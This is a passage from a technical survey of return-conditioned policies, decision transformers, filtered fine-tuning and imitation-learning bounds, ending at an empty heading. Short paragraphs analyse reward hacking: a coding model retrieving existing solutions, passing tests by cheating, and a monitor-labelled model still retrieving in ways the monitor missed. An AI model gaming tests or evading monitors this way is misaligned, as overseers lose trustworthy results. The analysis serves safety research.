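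Over 20 runs per task, upside-down reinforcement learning roughly matched one standard algorithm on a lunar landing simulation but did worse than another. It beat both on a video game, did well at controlling a swimming robot, and learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly than its competitors. When the experimenters withheld all reward until the last step, the competing algorithms became unstable, slowed down or failed, while the method kept much of its performance.

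Kumar and colleagues developed a similar loop at the same time and acknowledged that it performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning algorithms. Their more effective version conditions on the advantage instead of the return, and fits a value function to compute the advantage. Both groups had to keep the network from ignoring the target, so they multiplied the network's internal signals by a function of the target. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they simply attached the command to the state.

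### The decision transformer

Chen and colleagues removed the loop and trained on a fixed dataset. They also replaced the small networks with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. It reads an attempt as a sequence of tokens in groups of three:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here R̂ₜ is the return-to-go at step t. The network takes the last K steps (3K tokens) as input and predicts each action from the tokens up to and including the current state. Training it to also predict states and returns did not improve performance.

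The decision transformer was tested on Atari games, simulated robots and the key-and-door world. The Atari dataset contained 500,000 steps, 1% of what a learning agent had recorded. Scores are scaled so that 100 matches a professional player on Atari and an expert policy on the robots. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) was then the leading reinforcement learning method for fixed datasets.

| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | Behavior cloning |
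|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Walking and running robots, average of nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Key and door, 10,000 random attempts | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

The Breakout lead is uncertain because the three runs varied by about 98 points around their mean. The key-and-door result is more striking because the decision transformer produced near-optimal paths when asked for success, even though its dataset contained only random attempts, which succeed about 3% of the time. Delaying rewards also had little effect on it. On the best dataset for the robot Hopper, moving the whole return to the end lowered the decision transformer's score from 107.6 to 107.3, while CQL's fell from 111.0 to 9.0.

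A simpler explanation is that the decision transformer just imitates the best attempts. Chen and colleagues tested this by training a model to imitate only the top 10% of the data. Across eight robot datasets, this model scored an average of 56.7, against 56.1 for the decision transformer, so the return label did not improve the average score there. On Atari, where data were scarce, imitating the top 10% scored only 28.5 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong. Keeping the poor attempts seems to help when there are too few good ones to learn from.

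### A small network does about as well

In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) asked which parts of these methods matter. They replaced the transformer with a two-hidden-layer feedforward network that takes only the current state and a target as input. On the robot locomotion tasks it averaged 54.7, compared with 57.0 for the decision transformer, 56.2 for cloning the top 10% and 63.0 for their own run of CQL. The *Survey* concludes from this comparison that the performance comes from the conditioning, not the transformer architecture.

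That conclusion may not extend to Atari, which Emmons and colleagues did not test. When Chen and colleagues gave the decision transformer only the current step, its Pong score dropped from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest the history helps the network identify which policy in the data it is continuing.

In a set of mazes where a four-legged robot has to reach a given location, the choice of what to condition on mattered more than the architecture. Conditioning on the return gave an average score of 25.6, and conditioning on the location gave 53.5. Most of the recorded attempts in these mazes cover only parts of the route, so a good policy has to combine pieces of different attempts, which researchers call *stitching*. A return label helps little with this. All of the supervised methods also did badly on robot data from random policies, where return conditioning averaged 3.8 and CQL averaged 10.1.

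Emmons and colleagues concluded that loss on held-out data is not a reliable guide for choosing a network's settings. In a simulated kitchen, they trained networks with different settings that had nearly identical held-out losses, but the returns differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

These scores are now out of date. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compares the original decision transformer with its successors on the nine robot datasets. It also measures the gap between the return requested and the return obtained. Yang and Zhang requested returns from the benchmark's minimum to its maximum, ran each request 30 times, and took the root-mean-square difference. In the table, DC is a later variant of the decision transformer, QT and QCS add a learned value function, and Q-ALIGN DT is Yang and Zhang's own method. The scores are averages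 computed from the paper's totals.

| Method | Learned value function | Average score | Gap between request and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | No | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| DC | No | 82.2 | 17.9 |
| QT | Yes | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | Yes | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | Yes | 95.2 | 9.0 |

The highest scores now come from methods that add a value function back. In one of the medium-sized mazes, the original decision transformer scores 4.3, while three of these methods score between 78.6 and 85.6. QT and QCS push the policy toward the action with the highest predicted value regardless of the target return, which explains both their high scores and the large gaps between their target and achieved returns. A developer who picks either one for its performance also reintroduces the optimization of a learned prediction, which Chen and colleagues were trying to avoid.

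Q-ALIGN DT instead uses its value function to penalize the policy when a higher requested return leads to an action with a lower predicted value. During training, it shifts the requested return up or down by a random amount and compares the predicted values of the actions chosen before and after the shift. Yang and Zhang prove that, under idealized assumptions, the policy approaches the action with the highest predicted value as the requested return grows without limit. The policy therefore behaves like a controllable imitator when the requested return is moderate and like an ordinary value maximizer when it is extreme.

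### When the policy misses the requested return

Earlier results on the gap between requested and obtained returns looked better. Srivastava and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.98 between the two on the lunar lander, and Chen and colleagues found strong correlations on every task. In the game Seaquest, the decision transformer exceeded the best return in its data when asked for a higher one. But a strong correlation does not rule out large errors on particular requests.

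Emmons and colleagues show how such errors arise. One of their datasets mixes a walking robot's mediocre attempts with expert ones. A request for a return of 100 produced 70, and a request for 110 produced 105. The network had learned the two kinds of behavior and switched between them, with nothing in between. An operator who tested requests only up to 100 would have had no warning of the jump.

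On HalfCheetah, a running robot task, Yang and Zhang found that the requested return barely affected the return several methods achieved. Part of the gap between requested and achieved returns comes from the test, which requests returns far above anything in the weaker datasets. Their own method scores at most about 65 on one of these datasets, so it misses a request for 100 by at least about 35 points. But unreachable targets don't explain why a policy would do the same thing when asked for a low return as when asked for a high one. The target has little influence on such a policy, which is close to plain behavior cloning.

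Developers treat the target return as a setting to tune. Emmons and colleagues chose a different target for each group of tasks and left open how to choose one without running the policy. A target that is too low yields mediocre behavior, and one that is too high conditions the network on returns absent from its training data. Training further on the policy's own attempts, as in online decision transformers, can add the missing returns but also restores the outer loop.

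### Ratings in a language model's prompt

For a language model, the label can be ordinary text. A developer takes questions and answers, writes each answer's rating in front of it, such as "rating: 2 out of 5", and trains the model to predict the answer from the question and the rating. When the model is used, the prompt contains "rating: 5 out of 5". Chen and colleagues note that earlier work on controlled text generation mostly conditions on a fixed category, while in reinforcement learning the remaining return changes with every reward. If the model writes one answer and receives one rating, there is no remaining return to update, so the rating works like a fixed category.

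Bayes' rule applies with the whole answer y as the action:

π(y | x, top rating) = π₀(y | x) · P(top rating | x, y) / P(top rating | x).

The rating in this formula is the one the rater gave, even if it was mistaken. If raters give top marks to confident but false answers, prompting the model for top marks makes those answers more common. Based on the Qwen Team's figures for coding agents, cloning the passing attempts once would raise the share of attempts that retrieve an existing solution from 4.3% to 5.2%. A model trained on all the attempts, each labeled "passed" or "failed", would ideally reach the same 5.2% when prompted with "passed", and 3.0% when prompted with "failed".

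If a rating, such as "6 out of 5", never occurred in the training data, the formula does not determine what the model will write. A developer also has to check that the rating affects the output at all, because ratings easily lost their effect on the robot policies.

If a monitor has flagged attempts that retrieved a solution, a developer can add its verdict as a second label and ask the model for "passed, no retrieval". An ideal model would then avoid the flagged behavior but still retrieve solutions in ways the monitor had missed.

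### Adding a limit on costs

Constrained decision transformers apply the same idea to robots. Schmidhuber's commands could already include costs such as time, energy and pain. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) added a cost token to the decision transformer's sequence, so each step includes both the reward and the cost still to come. An operator might ask for a return of 80 at a cost of at most 10, and both numbers go down as the attempt proceeds. The operator can change the cost limit without retraining the model.

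Adding a cost token did not keep the decision transformer within the cost limit. Liu and colleagues trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots to run or circle inside boundaries, and scaled the costs so that the limit was 1. A decision transformer with only the added token had an average cost of 4.42 across the five tasks, and 11.83 on one of them. The requested return and cost often conflict because no attempt in the data combines so high a return with so low a cost. The network then has no example of which request to prioritize.

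They added artificial training examples. When a requested return was impossible within the requested cost limit, they took the highest-return attempt that stayed within the limit and relabeled it with the impossible request. From these examples, the network learns to miss the requested return rather than exceed the cost limit. They also had the network output a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. With both changes, the average cost fell to 0.72 and every task stayed within its limit. Cloning only the safe attempts gave a lower average cost, 0.39, but also a lower average reward, 71.0 compared with 83.0.

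Wachi and colleagues found that the obtained cost can miss its target just as the return does. The constrained decision transformer exceeded the cost limit on some tasks, including two of the nine in their main comparison, and was far more cautious than necessary on others. Their own method keeps the trained policy and searches for better return and cost targets by running it. The search starts from a pair of targets known to be safe and moves only to pairs that a statistical model predicts will stay within the limit. This method satisfied the constraint on all nine tasks. Its safety guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the statistical model being accurate, and Wachi and colleagues say that a few unsafe runs may occur.

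Meeting several cost limits at once remains difficult. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard constrained decision transformer severely violated its limits when given combinations absent from its training data. Its own method trains a separate network for each limit to predict which returns are feasible, then combines the predictions into one target. *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-Based Constraints* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) addresses the lack of stitching by relabeling attempts with learned value functions, so value functions are returning to constrained methods too.

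All of these methods depend on the hazard having been recorded as a cost. In Liu and colleagues' data, a step counted as a violation if the robot crossed a boundary or, in the running tasks, went too fast. If a drone in such a dataset had hit a bystander while staying inside the boundary and under the speed limit, the recorded cost would be zero. Requesting zero cost would not make that collision less likely, and requesting a high return would make it more likely if flying through the bystander's position led to a higher return.

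## Expert iteration and training on filtered samples

Return conditioning leaves the recorded behavior unchanged and varies the return the operator requests. Expert iteration includes an outer loop by design, because each improved policy improves the next search or batch of samples.

### Learning from search

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They tested it on the board game Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. They call the search the *expert* and the neural network the *apprentice*. Each round has four steps.

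1. The apprentice plays against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. In each position, the expert searches for a good move.
3. A new network learns to imitate the expert by supervised learning.
4. The new network guides the expert's next searches.

The expert was Monte Carlo tree search, which rates moves by playing out many simulated games. It ran 10,000 simulations per position, favoring moves that had won often or that it had hardly tried. It also gave a bonus to moves the network gave a high probability, and this bonus shrank as simulations accumulated. Search with a trained network won 97% of its games against search without one. Using the network halved the search's speed, but doubling the simulations in a search without a network won only 56% of games against the same search with the original number.

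The supervised step minimizes

L = −Σ (n(s, a) / n(s)) ln π(a | s),

where n(s, a) counts the simulations that went through move a, out of n(s) in total. This is the weighted imitation loss again, with a move's share of the simulations as its weight. Compared with REINFORCE from the same starting network, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster, improved in every round and varied little across five training runs. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, then the latest champion program available to the public, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move.

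DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go with roughly 100,000 times as much training computation. DeepMind later extended it to chess and shogi as AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new expert only if it beat the current one, a check that Anthony and colleagues did not find necessary for Hex.

Board games suit this method well. The program can simulate the game exactly, and the rules define winning, so the proxy reward and the true reward are the same. The search also tries every move in the current position at least once, so it can find strong moves that the apprentice would almost never play. The imitation loss then trains the new network to match the expert, however far the expert is from the old network.

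### The language-model form

In the usual version for language models, the "expert" is a selection from the model's own samples. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe a standard form called RAFT, also known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning:

1. Draw n answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score them and keep the ones with the highest reward, typically those that pass.
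3. Fine-tune the model on the answers that remain.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new model, or stop.

Drawing more samples per prompt makes hard problems more likely to enter the training data. Xiong and colleagues drew 4 answers per prompt in each round, while Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, drew 192 per prompt in a single round. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 4 samples have about a 4% chance of containing a solution, and 192 samples have about an 85% chance.

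Step 2 can use either a pass filter or best-of-n. If all n answers are wrong, a pass filter skips the prompt, while best-of-n still keeps one answer. Many papers call best-of-n "rejection sampling", but *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that it can differ from rejection sampling in the statistical sense. In statistics, rejection sampling accepts each sample with a probability that makes the accepted samples follow a chosen target distribution. A pass filter does this, and its target is the model's own distribution conditioned on the answer passing. Best-of-n produces a distribution that depends on n.

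Developers also choose where each round of training starts. RAFT continues from the current model, while STaR (2022) retrains the original pretrained model every time. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, also restarts from the same base checkpoint each round and trains on all the verified trajectories collected so far, to avoid drift. Restarting discards the changes that earlier rounds made to the network, but the effects of their selection remain because the newest data still come from a model shaped by earlier filtering. *Agent Q* (2024) notes that filtered fine-tuning has no explicit penalty on divergence, which is limited only by the number of training rounds.

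Filtering also needs correct samples to select. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) points out that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, neither fine-tuning on correct answers nor a more sophisticated policy gradient can make progress. STaR addresses this on difficult problems by putting the correct answer in the prompt and having the model write the reasoning that leads to it.

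### The gradient of the log success rate

Let C be the set of answers to a prompt x that pass, and let p be the probability that the model produces one of them:

p = Σ π(y | x), summed over y in C.

Differentiating the logarithm gives

∇ ln p = ∇p / p = Σ [ π(y | x) / p ] ∇ ln π(y | x), where the sum is again over y in C.

The ratio in brackets is the probability of the answer y, given that it passes. The right side is therefore the average of ∇ ln π over passing answers, and fine-tuning on fresh passing answers follows this gradient. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, p is also the expected reward, so this gradient equals the gradient of expected reward, divided by the success rate p.

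Davis and Recht show that this is exact if the developer keeps sampling until a set number of answers have passed. With a fixed number of samples n, some prompts yield no passing answer and drop out. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the expected gradient then follows a truncated version of the log success rate. Summing its terms gives

∇p · (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p.

The factor multiplying ∇p never exceeds n, so drawing few samples limits the extra weight on hard problems. The table gives this factor for several methods. GRPO, one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, draws a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The GRPO column uses Davis and Recht's idealized formula, 1/√(p(1 − p)).

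| Success rate | REINFORCE | Filtered, n = 4 | Filtered, n = 64 | Log success rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.9 | 47 | 100 | 10 |

All of these methods update the model in the same direction on any single prompt and differ only in how much weight they give each prompt. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the rescalings to the plain success rate. They add that under any of them, a flexible enough model trained to the optimum would put all its probability on passing answers. For a model that repairs software, those answers include any patch that passes the tests by cheating.

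*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, treats the logarithm as the principled objective and ordinary reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to it. Its algorithm divides by the number of successes instead of the number of samples, and it outperformed GRPO in every setting tested. This is evidence that the weighting matters in practice, although the algorithm also subtracts the average reward and so makes some use of failures.

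The factors in the table apply when the trainer averages over each prompt's passing answers before combining prompts. Many implementations instead pool all the passing answers, which cancels the division by p and restores REINFORCE's lower weight on hard prompts. In Chaudhry's mixed dataset, hard problems made up 34 of the 100 prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 passing answers.

### Several steps on one batch

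Sampling is slow, so developers usually take many gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the answers come from an older policy, π_old, and the identity no longer holds. With a large batch, the loss on one prompt is, up to a constant,

KL(π_old⁺ ‖ π) = −ln p + KL(π_old⁺ ‖ π⁺),

where the plus sign marks a policy's distribution over passing answers only, and p is the current policy's success rate. The last term starts at zero and grows if the mix of passing answers changes. Suppose three quarters of the passing patches repair a bug in one way and a quarter in another. Further training on that batch reduces failures but also pulls the model back toward the same three-to-one mix. The reinforcement learning objective has no such pull, because it gives every passing answer the same value.

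The formula also shows that a model trained to fit the filtered data closely can end up far from the policy that generated them. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that the KL divergence between a policy's passing answers and the policy itself is −ln p. A perfect fit to the passing answers therefore moves the policy by 0.5 nats on a problem it solves 60% of the time, and by 4.6 nats on a problem it solves 1% of the time.

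Xiong and colleagues tested a variant, RAFT++, that restores the reinforcement learning gradient in the later steps by applying clipped importance weights to each token in the passing answers. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 52.3% to 56.1%. Using the weights without clipping did worse than plain RAFT. RAFT++ closed most of the gap between RAFT and GRPO without training on failed answers, but this required a loss that is no longer ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

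### What failures add

In the earlier example with two ways of repairing a bug, the first repair passes 45 times and fails 5 times among 100 attempts, while the second passes 15 times and fails 35 times. Fine-tuning on the 60 passing attempts leads to a 75/25 split between the repairs, and more training on that batch doesn't change it. If each pass counts as +1 and each failure as −1, the first repair has a net weight of +40 and the second −20, so training keeps pushing the second repair's probability toward zero.

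If successes earn a reward of 1, giving failures −1 instead of 0 doubles the expected first update but doesn't change its direction. With fresh samples, including failures can still reduce the random noise in the update. When training takes several steps on old data, including them also changes where training ends up.

Old failures are also dangerous to train on, because pushing their probabilities toward zero improves the objective without limit. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on grade-school math problems with signed rewards and a fixed batch. It improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs were degenerate. Dropping the failures prevents the collapse, but the model then needs fresh samples sooner.

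The tapered method keeps the full weight on successes. It multiplies each failure's weight by the ratio of that answer's current probability to its old probability, capped at 1, so the push against a failure fades as the failure becomes rare. In the example with two repairs, the model ends up choosing the second about 13% of the time, compared with 25% under the pass filter. The expected pass rate is 82% instead of 75%, from the same 100 attempts.

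In the experiments, training on successes alone was stable but substantially less accurate than the tapered method. Accuracy peaked when successes carried about 10–20% of the total weight. The tapered method kept its advantage over several rounds of fresh sampling. A version that kept one passing answer per problem and filled the rest of the batch with failures reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a random selection of attempts.

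However, Xiong and colleagues found that prompts on which every answer failed were especially harmful to REINFORCE. An update on such a prompt lowers the probability of every sampled answer without indicating a better one. Excluding these prompts accounted for most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE, because GRPO ignores any group in which every answer gets the same reward.

### Comparisons with online reinforcement learning

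Online reinforcement learning updates the model on new samples throughout training. Xiong and colleagues compared it with filtered fine-tuning on about 860,000 mathematics problems, drawing new samples for both in every round. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks. It includes PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that also trains a value function.

| Method | Trains on failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
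|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed around round 100 and GRPO overtook it. The RAFT++ model, trained only on successes, had quickly started giving less varied answers, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of exploration.

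Chaudhry found a much larger gap on a synthetic counting task with at most 100 training problems. Filtered fine-tuning used one set of samples from the base model, while GRPO drew new samples 300 times. On the 73 problems the base model sometimes solved, GRPO reached 77.8% test accuracy, while filtered fine-tuning reached 66.9%, about the same as the untrained model's 67.3%. The filtered method had 27 tuning runs, and GRPO had none. Three rounds of filtering with fresh samples reached 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap.

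The two results are compatible if much of the benefit comes from repeatedly sampling the improved model. Chaudhry did not test filtering with new samples from the updated model at every step, so the remaining 70% of the gap could come from fresher data, training on failures, a higher learning rate or GRPO's larger number of samples. The 3.2-point gain from iterating is also not much larger than the 2.3-point change that sometimes appeared when the same model ran on a different machine.

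Most of GRPO's improvement was on hard problems, where the untrained model scored 29.0%, filtered fine-tuning between 23.3% and 29.7%, and GRPO between 40.7% and 58.0%. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the untrained model solved 98.0% of a 100-problem sample, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. On this task, reinforcement learning made rare successes more reliable but didn't extend the set of problems the model could solve. Filtered fine-tuning is also meant to make rare successes more reliable, but it was less effective.

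For agents, sampling also costs money, because each attempt may involve dozens of calls to outside services. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, estimate that 50 steps of GRPO on a web research agent cost about $350 in search fees, and that each step takes 20 to 30 minutes. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent entirely offline, first on 33,000 filtered trajectories and then on pairs of better and worse attempts. The table compares it with two agents that were trained further with online reinforcement learning. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web, and BrowseComp-ZH is its Chinese counterpart.

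| Agent | Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-v2, 30B | Supervised | 24.4 | 28.3 |
| | With online reinforcement learning | 35.3 | 44.1 |
| DeepDive, 9B | Supervised | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| | With online reinforcement learning | 6.3 | 15.1 |
| OffSeeker, 8B | Supervised | 10.6 | 24.2 |
| | With offline preference pairs | 12.8 | 26.6 |

Online training added up to 16 points for one agent and almost nothing for another, so these results don't show how much it helps in general. Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong research agents don't need online training, but WebExplorer, an agent of the same size as OffSeeker that used online reinforcement learning, scored higher on both tests, at 14.6 and 31.8. OffSeeker's supervised data also came from stronger models, so its scores show how well a small model can copy a better one, and are little evidence of how far a model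 can improve by filtering its own attempts.

Developers in 2026 often combine filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *CUA-Master* runs rounds of filtered fine-tuning, then switches to reinforcement learning to get past a plateau. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) reverses the order by training separate specialists with GRPO, then fine-tuning a single model on their successful attempts. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) places filtered fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes four candidate solutions per question, a language model rejects those with poor reasoning or shortcuts, and a fresh copy of the pretrained model is fine-tuned on the rest. At that point the fresh copy has had no reinforcement learning updates, but it has learned to imitate a policy that has, along with any reward-seeking habits that the filter missed.

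## When low training loss guarantees good performance

When supervised training loss falls, the policy is getting better at predicting recorded actions, but it may not perform better when it acts. A *reduction* is a proof that a small error on the supervised problem implies a small loss on the original problem.

*On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (2024) defines a reduction from problem A to problem B as a pair of maps. One map turns each example of A into an example of B, and the other turns a solution of B back into a solution of A. The proof must show that any solution of B within a stated distance of the best possible becomes a solution of A within another stated distance of the best possible. A reduction can be correct but useless if the second distance is too large, for example if a 1% error on B guarantees only that the solution of A is at most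 100% worse than the best possible.

### Compounding errors in behavior cloning

Once a behavior-cloned policy acts, its own choices determine which states it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can therefore compound. Let H be the *horizon*, the number of steps in an attempt, and let ε be the probability that the clone departs from the expert in a state taken from the expert's own attempts. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

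cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + H²ε.

Over H steps, the clone makes at least one mistake with probability at most Hε. A mistake may lead to a state the expert never visited, where the training data give no information about what the clone will do. In the worst case, it then incurs the full cost on every remaining step, up to H steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

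*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which the quadratic growth occurs. A program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, and errs with probability ε. When it runs on its own, it uses its previous prediction instead. In a two-valued sequence, one error can make all later predictions wrong until another error flips them back. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the paper's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

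The bound holds for every cost function with values between 0 and 1, including ones nobody has specified. If the expert rarely causes some kind of harm and H²ε is small, the clone rarely causes it either.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The standard repair is to train on states that the learner itself reaches. Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms that gradually shift control from the expert to the learner. One of them trains a separate policy for every step, which is impractical for long tasks, and the other produces a random mixture of policies, some worse than others. Ross and colleagues replaced these with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which produces a single policy:

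1. Record the expert at work and fit a policy to the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, fit a new policy and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + uHε + a constant.

Here ε is the best single policy's average error over the states collected in all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. When the bug-fixing model opens the wrong file, an expert can close it, so u is about one or two steps and the bound grows only in proportion to H. If the model deletes the only copy of the code, no expert can recover it, so u can be as large as H and the bound grows quadratically again.

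The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH. It also assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning one with a single well-defined minimum, but a neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, Super Mario Bros., and handwriting recognition, and it outperformed earlier approaches on the two games.

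DAgger has an outer loop that collects data repeatedly, but the loop does not use reward. The learner's behavior determines which states enter the data, and the expert determines the correct actions, so repeated data collection does not by itself select for reward. In expert iteration on Hex, by contrast, the search that supplies the labels favors moves that win, so reward enters through the labels. Filtered fine-tuning of a language model has no expert and treats every action the model took in a passing attempt as correct.

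### When the quadratic growth disappears

Behavior cloning can avoid the quadratic growth even without an expert on call. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that one policy handles every step, and that the learner chooses among M candidate policies, one of which matches the expert exactly. Consider a candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of whole attempts. The probability that it agrees with all n demonstrations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). The probability that any candidate this bad survives all the demonstrations is therefore at most M·e^(−pn). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives

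p = ln(M/δ) / n.

With 1,000 demonstrations, a million candidates and 99% confidence, every surviving candidate departs from the expert in at most 1.8% of attempts. The formula does not depend on the horizon, so the bound is the same whether an attempt lasts 10 steps or 10,000.

Until the clone first departs from the expert, it visits exactly the states the expert would have visited, so its expected loss is at most p times the largest possible return. This bound is p for any horizon H when a whole attempt earns 1 or 0, as with the bug-fixing model, but rises to pH when every step can earn up to 1.

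This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose bound takes the error per step as given. If a clone departs from the expert in 1.8% of attempts that last 10,000 steps, its error per step can be as low as two in a million. However, the result depends on its assumptions. With a separate policy for each step, ln M grows in proportion to H. Learning from human demonstrators takes more data because they don't always act the same way.

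### Older reductions of reinforcement learning to classification

Without an expert to imitate, a reduction also needs another source of correct answers. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, Langford and Zadrozny (2005) turn a task of H steps into H classification problems. Each classifier chooses the action at one step and is scored by the expected reward when the previously trained classifiers handle the earlier steps and an optimal policy handles the later ones. They prove that the combined policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible expected return, equals the sum of the classifiers' regrets.

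The equality holds in any environment, with any number of states, but the scores depend on an optimal policy, which is what the learner is trying to find. Langford and Zadrozny stress that they do not claim that reinforcement learning is classification. Predicting well does not show which past actions were responsible for a later reward. They also acknowledge that the analysis hides the problems of exploring and generating training examples.

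Breaking each problem further into yes-or-no questions weakens the guarantee. If the yes-or-no classifier at some step has regret r, that step can add as much as 4√(rA) to the policy's regret, where A is the sum of what each available action would lose compared with the best one. If A is 1, a classifier regret of 1% can add as much as 0.4 to the policy's regret from that step alone.

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a gradual method called conservative policy iteration. Each round finds a policy that looks better than the current one and mixes a small share of it into the current policy. The resulting policy is an improvement whenever the learner solves a certain regression problem well. Because each change is small, it reaches states close to those used to estimate which policy was better.

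*Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a page on John Langford's website, lists such results and their assumptions. Some need a simulator that can generate outcomes on demand, some a way to reset the environment, and some access to an optimal policy during training. Return conditioning uses only a fixed set of scored attempts, which provides none of these.

### When a conditioned policy earns the return it is asked for

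Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved two theorems about return conditioning. One concerns the ideal conditioned policy, which a perfect fit to unlimited data would produce. It compares the return the operator requests with the return this policy earns:

average of f(s₁) − J(π_f) ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H².

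Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The symbols have these meanings:

- f(s₁) is the target return in the starting state s₁.
- J(π_f) is the expected return of the ideal policy π_f when it receives that target.
- α is the *return coverage*. From every starting state, the base policy must earn exactly the target return with at least this probability.
- ε measures randomness in the environment. For any state and action, the reward or the next state may differ from its usual value with at most this probability.

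The theorem also requires a consistent target, one that falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in decision transformers.

If the environment is deterministic, even with a random starting state, ε is zero and so is the right-hand side. The ideal policy then earns exactly the requested return, provided that return occurs in the data with positive probability, and requesting the best possible return gives an optimal policy. A language model that edits files and runs reliable tests comes close to this case, unlike one that browses the live web or is judged by human raters.

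A little randomness can make the bound useless. With ε at 0.1%, α at 10% and 100 steps, the bound is 120, while no policy can earn more than 100.

### An example that more data cannot fix

An example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues has one step and two actions. With the parameter ε set to 0.1, the good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad action does so with probability 0.1; otherwise the reward is 0. The base policy takes the good action only 10% of the time.

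In 10,000 attempts, the base policy takes the good action 1,000 times and receives a reward of 1 in 900 of them. It takes the bad action 9,000 times and also receives the reward in 900 of them. Half of the rewarded attempts therefore used the good action, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 picks each action half the time. Its average return is 0.5, which is better than the base policy's 0.18 but worse than the 0.9 from always taking the good action.

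Collecting another million attempts from the base policy would only confirm the even split. Changing the target return doesn't help either, because the only other return in the data is 0, and a policy conditioned on 0 takes the good action about 1% of the time. The data are enough to identify the better action, since its average payoff is 0.9 and the other's is 0.1. But conditioning chooses actions by how often they came before a success rather than by their average payoff, and a poor action that the base policy takes constantly can come before many successes.

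Making the environment less random does not necessarily help. If ε is 0.01, the good action yields a reward 99% of the time, but the base policy in the example takes it only 1% of the time. The conditioned policy still takes each action half the time and has an expected return of 0.5. In the theorem, ε and α shrink together, so ε/α stays close to one half.

With rewards of 0 and 1, a single round of filtered fine-tuning or reward-weighted regression has the same ideal policy, so it would also stop at 0.5. Further rounds on fresh data would improve the policy, but they require the outer loop.

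### Conditioning on luck

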